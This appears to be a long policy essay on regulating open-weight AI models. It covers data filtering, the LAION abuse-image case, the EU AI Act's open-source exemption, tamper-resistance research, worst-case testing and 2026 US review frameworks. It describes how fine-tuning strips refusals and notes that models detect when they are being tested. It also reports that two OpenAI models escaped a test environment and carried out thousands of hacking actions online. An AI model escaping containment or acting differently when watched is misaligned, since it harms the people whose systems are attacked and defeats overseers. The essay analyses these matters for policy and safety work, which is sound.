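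According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering also seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. A publisher can look for papers on virology, but it can't remove everything that helps a model write a fraudulent email, since a model can learn the same skill from ordinary business letters. Filters for very large datasets also make mistakes, cost money and can lower the quality of the remaining data.

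The evidence supports requiring publishers of highly capable models to consider filtering training data for a few severe dangers, mainly those that require specialised knowledge, and to test whether the filtering worked. No publisher could meet a rule that every model must continue to lack this knowledge whatever anyone does to it. The tests should include an attempt to restore the knowledge. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes one way to do this with Evo 2. The evaluators fine-tune the model on viral sequences, then check whether it can handle related viruses, predict the effects of mutations and predict how dangerous a virus is. They also examine the model's internal layers, because its outputs may not show everything it has learned.

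### Sexual abuse images in training data

Image models provide a second example of how a publisher's data can affect later misuse. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset covering billions of online images, included known images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used the dataset to train popular image models, including Stable Diffusion. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008.

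LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, took it down. It later put it back online with thousands of links removed, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reported. Removing the links helped developers who trained new models but could not change existing copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the models trained on the old version.

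The publishers of these image models chose the dataset and could have checked it, even though they did not collect the images. Fortune (2023) reports that the Stanford researchers identified the material with help from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other charities. A publisher could have asked for the same help before training. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) links the case to AI developers' frequent failure to keep or share clear records of what they trained on. Without such records, nobody outside the company can tell which models a contaminated dataset has affected.

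Removing illegal images is necessary but may not be enough. Fortune notes that, until the Stanford finding, researchers thought image models produced abuse material by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children. A model can presumably still do this after its publisher has removed every illegal image. To make it harder, the publisher would also have to leave out pornography or pictures of children. Leaving out pornography is the more obvious choice, and it fits the finding that filters work best on broad categories. The model might then be worse at drawing the human body, and a determined user could fine-tune it on the missing material.

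EU law now makes data choices relevant here. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems that providers design for this purpose, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material if the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

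The law's recitals, which explain how to read it, list possible measures, starting with data cleaning and followed by refusal training and output filters, among others. The recitals also fit the control principle quite closely. A provider that keeps control of a system, for example by running it on a website, may have to monitor and report misuse. When people get around the safeguards, the corrective measures the provider should take depend on how it distributed the system, including whether the release was open source.

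Providers have to plan for foreseeable ways around their safeguards that need no "significant technical modification", but the recitals don't define this phrase. If a few hours of fine-tuning counts as significant, a publisher of weights could comply even if its safeguards are easy to remove. If not, data cleaning becomes much more important, because it is among the few measures that might survive fine-tuning. It is also unclear whether the ban covers releasing only a weights file, because it applies to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model is only one component of a system. A publisher that releases a complete image generator is more clearly covered.

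### The EU's exemption for open-source models

Apart from this ban, the AI Act's data duties for most general-purpose models concern records and copyright. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current text. Under Articles 53 and 54, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to the companies that build the model into products. It must have a policy for complying with copyright law, including a way to respect rights that owners have reserved. It must also publish a summary of the training content and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

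The Act waives some of these duties for open-source models.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Technical documentation for authorities | Applies | Waived | Applies |
| Information for companies that integrate the model | Applies | Waived | Applies |
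| Representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | Applies | Waived | Applies |

A systemic-risk model gets no exemption, and its provider also has the risk-management duties in Article 55. For other open models, Article 53 does not require the publisher to filter dangerous knowledge from the training data. A publisher that trained a model on every virology paper would fully comply if it stated this in its summary and respected the owners' copyright.

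#### The conditions for the exemption

Publishing weights is not enough to qualify. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the conditions, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The publisher may require credit, or require people to share modified versions under similar terms. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target particular groups. It may verify users' identities before a download, provided it doesn't discriminate, for example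 by country of origin.

The publisher also can't charge for the model, directly or indirectly. A model fails this test if it is free for universities but not for companies, or if people can reach it only through the publisher's own website and the site charges for access or shows paid advertisements. The Commission also treats collecting users' personal data as a form of payment, unless the publisher uses the data only for security and makes no commercial gain from it. The publisher may still sell technical support or a premium version if the open model works without them.

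Finally, the weights must be public, along with information about the model's architecture and use. The information on use has to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its abilities and limits, and the technical means for building it into a product.

Inkling would have a good chance of qualifying if it posed no systemic risk. Its Apache 2.0 licence grants all the necessary rights, and nobody has to buy Thinking Machines Lab's paid fine-tuning service to run the model. The company's separate use policy might raise questions, but the guidelines allow reasonable safety terms. However, if Inkling's training passed the systemic-risk threshold, as the rough estimate suggests, the model can't qualify under any licence unless the company rebuts the presumption of systemic risk.

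The 2026 amendments did not change the exemption. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, mostly later deadlines for high-risk systems, new bans and stronger enforcement. None of them concerns open-source models. The exemption's wording in Osborne Clarke's copy also matches what the Commission quoted in 2025.

#### Why the exemption follows transparency

The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption, both from the Act's recitals. The first is that open-source models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. The second is that a model whose weights, architecture and instructions are public is already transparent, so the provider has less need to document it. The Commission still requires a copyright policy and a data summary because publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what data it was trained on or whether the provider respected copyright.

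Neither reason for the exemption is about control. The exemption waives the duty to document how the publisher trained and tested the model. An open-weight publisher can document this as easily as a closed developer can, and it is the only possible source for much of the information. An exemption based on control would instead waive duties that a publisher can't perform after release, such as monitoring private copies.

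The transparency argument is right that anyone with the weights can study the architecture or run new tests, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. But the weights don't contain a readable record of the training. A hospital can't learn from them which documents a filter removed, whether the publisher tried fine-tuning the model to restore the missing knowledge, or which of the publisher's tests the model failed. According to the European Commission, closed developers must tell product builders, among other things, where their training data came from and how they selected it. An open model's public instructions need not include any of this.

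In *Open Source and AI*, the consultancy inno3 similarly criticizes the Act's definition of open source as minimalist, because the definition guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to reproduce the model. The Act treats a model with public weights and secret data the same as a fully open model, with its data and code, even though the fully open model has a much stronger claim to an exemption based on transparency.

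The public summary fills only part of this gap because it describes what went into the model. Someone judging the model's safety also needs to know what the publisher took out and how well that worked. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had said about filtering and found that several mentioned it, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had tested the result.

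Supporters of the exemption could answer that paperwork discourages small publishers, which is a fair concern for a university department. But training a model in this class is already expensive. At the chip prices and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume, 10^23 FLOP costs about $330,000. An organisation that can spend this much can probably also write down what it did, especially if the form is short and regulators accept records that researchers keep anyway.

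A better exemption would waive documentation requirements only for information the publisher has already made public. Every publisher of a general-purpose model would then have to state what dangerous material it looked for, how it filtered the data, roughly how much it removed and how it tested the model afterwards. The full list of removed documents should go only to the authorities, because an attacker would learn from it exactly what to add back. The Act already requires the authorities to keep such information confidential.

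Waiving the representative is harder to defend on grounds of transparency, because publishing a model's weights does not give regulators a person to contact. The representative keeps the documentation for ten years and answers the authorities' questions about the model, even after someone has built it into a product. The waiver may do limited damage in practice, because the most capable Chinese and American open models are likely to count as systemic-risk models and so need a representative anyway.

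### California's disclosure law

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and treats open and closed models alike. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop it. The summary covers the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information. The developer must also disclose any use of synthetic data and describe how and why it cleaned or processed the data.

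California's law has a few exceptions, such as systems that serve only national security, but none for open-source models. The EU rule similarly requires a public summary for open models. California goes further by requiring developers to disclose data cleaning, which could make some information about filtering public. Its law also covers people who substantially modify a system, including by fine-tuning, whereas the EU rule covers them only when they make very large changes.

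AB 2013 is also narrower in that it doesn't require developers to prepare technical documentation for a regulator or to test whether their data made the model dangerous. A high-level summary can comply while revealing very little, and companies have reasons to keep it vague, including the risk that details will help copyright owners sue them. Legislators who want to know whether a publisher filtered out dangerous material would have to require that disclosure explicitly.

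## Safety training and testing before release

Before release, a publisher has full control over its model's safety training and testing. After the main training run, it can teach the model to refuse harmful requests and test it for as long as it likes. But if someone else edits the weights, the refusals may disappear, and tests of the original model may reveal little about the edited one. A law on safety training and testing therefore has to start from which refusals and test results still hold after release.

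### Why refusals are easy to remove

Safety training adjusts the weights to make refusals more likely, but it leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. Anyone who has the weights can adjust them again to make refusals less likely. This doesn't require teaching the model anything new, so it takes far less data and computing than the original training. Thinking Machines Lab describes refusal safeguards as shallow and cites research showing that they mainly affect the first few words of an answer.

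OpenAI's own researchers confirmed that further training can easily remove a model's refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests. Many people don't need to do this training themselves because, according to Casper and colleagues, others have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

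Tse and colleagues note that harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. The publisher's refusal tests cover only the version it uploaded, so a company that adapts the model would have to test its own version.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards survive such changes. One approach simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights until the attacks no longer work well. Another is circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues also tested. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this expensive. Ideally, removing the safeguards would cost about as much as training a new model, which is close to the condition Harris wanted governments to set for new open releases.

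Researchers often measure tamper resistance by fine-tuning a protected model on harmful examples and counting the steps until it gives harmful answers. People who propose a new defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Casper and colleagues found that even the best defences withstand only several hundred when other researchers attack them. One reason for the gap is that developers train each defence against a narrow range of attacks, and it may fail against others. Another is that a fine-tuning attack has many settings, and researchers who try only a few may miss the ones that work.

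In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test to deal with both problems. They used nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and typically tried 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering method. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They also gave each model a general exam and counted only attacks that lowered its score by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, some attacks produced a model that agreed to everything but had lost most of its ability; one model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%.

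All 21 models failed. For each, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74 while leaving general ability largely intact. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. One of the five extra defences lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 18% on the exam, compared with about 45% for the undefended version. A publisher that used this defence would make its model much worse for every user without making it safe.

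The team also applied seven published defences, and none withstood the full set of attacks without a large loss in the model's ability. Some did better against a much weaker attack that used few training steps and little harmful data. After careful tuning, one defence cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. So tamper-resistant training might eventually help against careless or half-hearted modification, even if it does little against a determined attacker.

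These results come mostly from models with at most 8 billion weights. In a smaller trial, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with, but Inkling is more than ten times larger than either. Hossain and colleagues also tested only refusals, so their results don't contradict the evidence that data filtering lasts longer.

### Testing what a model could become

A publisher also needs to know how dangerous its model would be without safeguards, since they may not last. A closed developer can reasonably test its product with the refusals, filters and monitoring in place, because that is how customers will use it. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight publisher should instead measure the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights. Before release, the publisher removes the model's refusals, trains it further in dangerous fields, gives it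 tools and then measures what it can do.

Whether a modified model still refuses harmful requests matters much less if it remains unable to help with anything catastrophic. If it can help, the original model's good refusal scores provide little reassurance.

#### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published a detailed test of this kind when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It left AI self-improvement, a third risk it tracks, out of the fine-tuning study because the model was far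 from the threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and perhaps a few million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss on biology tasks with a web browser, and another on hacking exercises with a computer terminal. They compared both versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and also compared the biology version with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

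In biology, the extra training helped considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests at least one existing open model came close. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI also ran four outside tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

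The training did little to improve the model's cybersecurity ability. The modified model did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. None of the models completed an attack on any of the five simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks. It failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon.

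The study also found that one safeguard had apparently not worked. OpenAI had cut several sets of biological training data by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction. The reduction was much milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, so the result is not strong evidence against filtering in general. But if OpenAI had only described its data policy, readers might have assumed it made the model safer.

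OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had reviewed the method beforehand and made 17 recommendations. But OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days, and it did not adopt all of the recommendations.

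The study is fairly convincing on the narrow question of how much risk gpt-oss added in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned their own model but not its competitors, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models. The added risk was therefore probably smaller than their comparison suggests.

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, and only the gpt-oss report described tests of hostile modification. None mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some publishers may have done this work without reporting it, but outsiders cannot tell. Thinking Machines Lab has since run a similar hostile-modification test on Inkling. The company wrote that showing a model does not advance dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to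 handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

### What worst-case tests cannot establish

A publisher tests its model with the tools available at the time, but people may use the weights for years. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they gave gpt-oss only simple tools, and that other researchers have got better results with systems that keep track of progress and divide a task among several agents. An attacker could also let the model try more times. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker would probably attract attention long before making that many attempts on a live system, but could search public code for flaws on private hardware unnoticed.

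Future attackers will also have better training material. They could fine-tune an old open model on the answers of a far stronger new one, much as Thinking Machines Lab used Kimi K2.5 for Inkling. Developers can't include those answers in tests before release because the newer models don't exist yet.

Results also go out of date as new models appear. In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models were still much less skilled than expert hackers. According to Thinking Machines Lab, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and had written working attacks. So a publisher can't rely on last year's reassuring result to release a new model. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the training data, training method, architecture, tools or form of release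 changes materially.

#### Which attacker?

A worst-case test also depends on what kind of attacker the publisher imagines. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that nobody can reliably interpret a test result without knowing what kind of attacker the publisher had in mind. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, equipment, money and time.

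Two of Zhang's examples show why this matters. One is a lone microbiology graduate student who has several months and access to a university laboratory, but little money or experience with AI. The student already knows the biology and might mainly want help with planning. The other is a group of five criminals who are good with AI but know little about their targets and want to be paid within a week. A company could call both attackers "moderately capable", but a test designed for one would miss much of what the other could do.

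Zhang looked at the published safety policies of twelve developers. One described the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others used undefined phrases such as "well-resourced", and some did not describe an attacker at all. Major publishers of open weights, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published nothing of the kind. Zhang wants developers to write down their assumptions before testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. This would take little effort and make it harder to pick a conveniently weak attacker afterwards. Zhang's attacker profiles are rougher than they look, because Zhang had to base the categories for money and time on records of past terrorist plots and network intrusions, most of which didn't involve AI.

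The amount of text a model can generate during a test can also change the result. Zhang cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute which found that models succeed at more cyber tasks when they can generate more text. A publisher that tests with a low limit will therefore tend to underestimate its model.

#### Small steps and missing evidence

Comparing a new model only with existing ones can also hide a gradual rise in risk. Suppose every new open model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biology. Each publisher can truthfully report that its release adds little, but after ten releases the best open model scores 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that publishers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. A regulator would need a fixed danger threshold in addition to the comparison.

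Even a thorough test can miss something. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on which modifications a worst-case test should include, and that trying all of them would cost too much. Many tests use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, so they measure the real danger only indirectly. Tse and colleagues add that the most advanced models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

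### What a regulator could fairly require

A legislature could require a result, such as safeguards that survive modification. It could require a process, meaning certain tests that the publisher must run. Or it could require only that the publisher disclose what it did.

#### A guarantee that safeguards hold

No publisher can currently promise that its safeguards will hold against anyone who has the weights. Hossain and colleagues broke the safeguards of every model they tried, and a general promise would also have to cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. The law could require less, for example that a safeguard survive 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. But the number of steps is a poor measure of protection, because running that many can be very cheap, as it was in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. Casper and colleagues warn that publishers might also design safeguards to pass the official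 test and neglect other attacks.

If a model would be really dangerous without its safeguards, a company that can't make it safe shouldn't release it. The company can't take the weights back, so doubts about the safeguards should count against release. People who favour openness accept versions of this argument. Thinking Machines Lab writes that releasing weights indiscriminately "is not a safe path forward", and Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of any model that crosses one of their red lines. The Centre for Future Generations wants the degree of openness to depend on demonstrated safety and context, with restrictions where there is a credible threat of misuse.

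The reply goes too far if it applies to every model. Someone might remove the refusals from a small translation model in minutes and still get no useful help with a weapon. A law requiring durable safeguards would ban that model too, without making anyone safer.

It makes more sense to base the rule on what the model can do once its safeguards are gone. A publisher would have to withhold the weights if worst-case tests showed that a modified version could cross a set danger threshold, unless the publisher had good evidence that a safeguard would prevent this. This is also a duty to achieve a result, but a publisher can always meet it by not publishing. Whether a government should have the power to block a release is a separate question.

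Because tests can miss dangers, the threshold should leave a margin for error. Tse and colleagues would set it lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. Some harmless models will then stay closed, and people who could have used them will lose out. Publishers can reduce this loss by offering monitored access or a fine-tuning service instead. As Thinking Machines Lab points out, a model that is too risky to publish today may become less risky as defences improve, and the publisher can release it then.

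#### Required tests

A duty to test covers only what the publisher controls. For the most capable models, the law could require the publisher to make versions that are as dangerous as it can make them, then test those versions with realistic tools and a stated attacker. The publisher would compare the results with those of existing models and with a fixed threshold. The EU already has a more general testing requirement. Tse and colleagues note that under the AI Act's code of practice, providers of systemic-risk models have to evaluate them and run adversarial tests.

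The rules would have to specify how hard a publisher must try when it attacks its own model. A company that makes a half-hearted attempt will get a reassuring result and permission to publish, so it has little reason to do better. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with some of the best training software in the industry, and a smaller publisher might need outside help to run an equally demanding test. Reviewers also need enough time to ask for changes that take longer than 14 business days. Publishers can feasibly wait for test results before releasing a model's weights. For example, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines was previewing a lighter model, Inkling-Small, but would release its weights only after testing.

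It would be absurd to require a university that publishes a small model to simulate an attacker with millions of dollars. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests working out the minimum that an evaluation has to reveal, and choosing the less burdensome test when two are equally effective. Researchers still have to find out which tests are equally effective, so a regulator should be able to update the list of required tests without new legislation. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and only simplified testing for open models well below that level. A regulator would have to keep adjusting these categories too, because a model well below today's best may still be more dangerous than anything available two years ago.

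#### Disclosure of tests

Disclosure is the least burdensome of these duties and could apply to many more models. A publisher would report what kind of attacker it assumed, how it modified the model, what tools and budget it used, what it found and what it did not test. A publisher that had done no worst-case testing would have to say so, and the prospect of embarrassment might persuade it to do some.

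Without a duty to report their tests, publishers decide how much to disclose. Willison wrote in *Inkling* that Thinking Machines Lab's model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. The lab described its tests more fully about two weeks later, when anyone could already download the weights. A law could require the fuller description at or before release.

Disclosure doesn't stop a publisher from releasing a dangerous model, and too much detail could help attackers. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms and kept the modified versions of gpt-oss private. The law could let publishers withhold such details from public reports but require them to share them with the regulator in confidence.

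A publisher that tested its model properly, reported the results honestly and stayed below the threshold would have met these duties even if somebody later found a new way to make the model dangerous.

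## Government review of the decision to publish

Publishing the weights is the last decision about a model that its developer fully controls. Until then, the developer can retrain the model, wait, offer access only through its own servers or drop the project. A government also has its best chance to prevent harm before publication, since afterwards it would have to find the people who misuse private copies. Nobody can recall the weights of a dangerous model that the government lets through, but blocking a harmless one deprives hospitals, researchers and small companies of a useful tool, and people may never notice the loss.

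### How much danger a release adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that releases should be judged by their marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. For example, a model that explains how to pick a lock adds very little risk if library books already explain it.

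The method has six steps. Suppose a company wants to publish a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and a regulator worries about attacks on hospitals.

1. Describe the threat, including who would attack and how. Here, criminals would use the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, break in and demand a ransom.
2. Estimate the risk without the release. Criminals already attack hospitals with stolen passwords, older tools and other models.
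3. Examine the existing defences. Hospitals keep backups, and software companies fix the flaws that people report to them.
4. Look for evidence that the release would add to the risk. The regulator could compare how many flaws similar teams find with the new model and with the tools they already have.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Software companies can use the same model to find and fix flaws, but a hospital may take months to install the fixes.
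6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty, for example about how skilled the criminals are.

Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. For example, researchers might show that a model could supply facts about a pathogen but not check whether a search engine supplied the same facts. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws but considerable for making fake intimate images of real people. Their conclusion about software is now out of date, because models have become far better at hacking since 2024. The method still works, but a regulator has to repeat the assessment as models improve.

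The result also depends on what the regulator compares the new model with. The right comparison is with the help an attacker can already get from existing open models, and from closed models despite their filters. Even if a closed model can find the same flaws, releasing the new model may still help attackers, because the closed model's developer can filter requests and close a criminal's account.

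#### What a delay can achieve

Marginal risk changes over time, so a delay is sometimes better than either a ban or an immediate release. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model in the hospital example would be worth $20 million a month to honest users. Misuse would cost $30 million a month for the first three months, until software companies had fixed most of the flaws the model can find, and $10 million a month after that. Publishing today would cause a net loss of $30 million over the first three months, then a net gain of $10 million a month.

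If the software companies get private access and fix the flaws before release, a three-month delay avoids the loss. Any further delay costs $10 million a month. But if nobody starts fixing the flaws until the weights are public, the delay only postpones the three months of losses. A government that asks a publisher to wait should therefore know who will use the delay and what they will do with it.

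### From monitoring in 2024 to a gap of months in 2026

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president, concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to act if a model crossed them.

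This was sensible advice for 2024, when the best open models gave attackers little help. It also committed the government to monitoring, which is only useful if officials learn about a danger early enough to act. With open weights, that means before the developer uploads them.

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, which now leaves governments little time to prepare. If a closed model can break into well-defended networks in January, people may be able to download an open model with a similar ability between May and August. Testing closed models gives officials some advance notice of what open models will soon be able to do, and they can use those months to warn software companies and get fixes installed.

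However, the estimate is an average for a group of models, so it is a poor guide to any particular release. A publisher could suddenly narrow the gap by releasing the weights of a previously closed model. Meta planned something close to this with Muse Spark 1.2, the release that led MacCarthy to argue for equal testing.

### The American dispute of 2026

In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order that would have required a 90-day government review of the most advanced models before release. President Trump rejected the draft on 21 May over concerns that it could weaken America's lead in AI, according to The Next Web. On 2 June he signed a much milder version. It told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August for developers to work with the government before releasing a model, according to a client note by Rubin, Gass and colleagues for the law firm Latham &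 Watkins. A company could give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release.

For closed models, voluntary review soon became closer to a requirement. OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available, but at the government's request it launched the model only to a small group of trusted partners. The administration cleared the broader launch in early July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes this as formalising a practice of government approval, even though OpenAI had officially agreed voluntarily.

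#### The exemption for open weights

The administration showed companies the framework on 4 August. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reported, citing people briefed on it, that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk", and it specifies that nothing in it restricts open models after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported that open models are exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as covering open-weight models made by American companies.

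The exemption was not necessarily permanent. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open weights. She also noted that Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, had met Trump and two cabinet members the week before. NVIDIA is a major American publisher of open weights, but his meeting with them alone doesn't show that Huang asked for the exemption or secured it.

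There are some reasons to start with closed models. They are usually the most capable, so new dangers are most likely to appear in them first. The incident that worried people most that summer also involved closed models. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet, mostly before anyone outside the company knew. The framework's security rules also require secure storage and detailed logs of who has access to a model, which make little sense for weights that anyone can download.

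But these rules make sense while the weights are still private. The exemption is also backwards, because the government asks to see the models that a developer can still withdraw but not the ones that nobody can recall. Fortune (2026) reported that the exemption could also help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer rules. A company that expected a difficult review could avoid it by publishing its weights.

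#### Kimi K3 and the Chinese models

The exemption did not settle what to do about Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open ones. A voluntary review works because American companies want to stay on good terms with the US government, but Moonshot AI and Alibaba have much less reason to. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

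The administration had also considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Other options were to put Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence, or to publish an official warning against using their models. Officials also complained increasingly loudly about distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and accused Chinese companies of using it to steal intellectual property.

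Most of these measures target a model's origin and supplier. They might be justified by worries about espionage or theft, but they wouldn't help determine whether Kimi K3 is more dangerous than an equally capable American model. They would also do little about copies people had already downloaded.

#### Amodei's alternative

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with companies that give theirs away, so it has an interest in rules that make publication harder. The principle is still sound because a publisher can test its model before anyone else has the weights, which is also why MacCarthy is right about Muse Spark. A capability threshold would also exempt most open models, because most are well below the frontier.

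A closed developer whose model fails the test can add filters, restrict access to vetted customers and try again. An open-weight publisher has fewer remedies, so the same test could stop many more open releases than closed ones. This disparity follows from a difference in what each developer can still do about the danger, though supporters of open models may see it as discrimination.

#### What the White House requires in December 2026

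The White House had not published the framework by September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not establish which models it covered. The best account of the open-weight exemption therefore still comes from people who attended the August briefings. Officials may have changed the exemption since then without announcing it.

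According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, a White House task force in December added a 31 December deadline for AI companies to hire outside safety auditors. Meta and NVIDIA, which both publish open weights, are among the companies that have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Their auditors may well look at open models, but on the public evidence, the White House does not require a publisher to submit a model to the government and wait for an answer before releasing open weights.

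### Three bills in Congress

Congress could replace these informal arrangements with law. An early draft from June 2026, which became the FRONTIER Act, relied on private audits of finished models and gave no federal agency a veto over release, as the privacy association IAPP pointed out. In September a group of senators went further, drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the senators' talks had stalled by the end of that month.

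By early December there were three serious bills. All of them would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, from both parties | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
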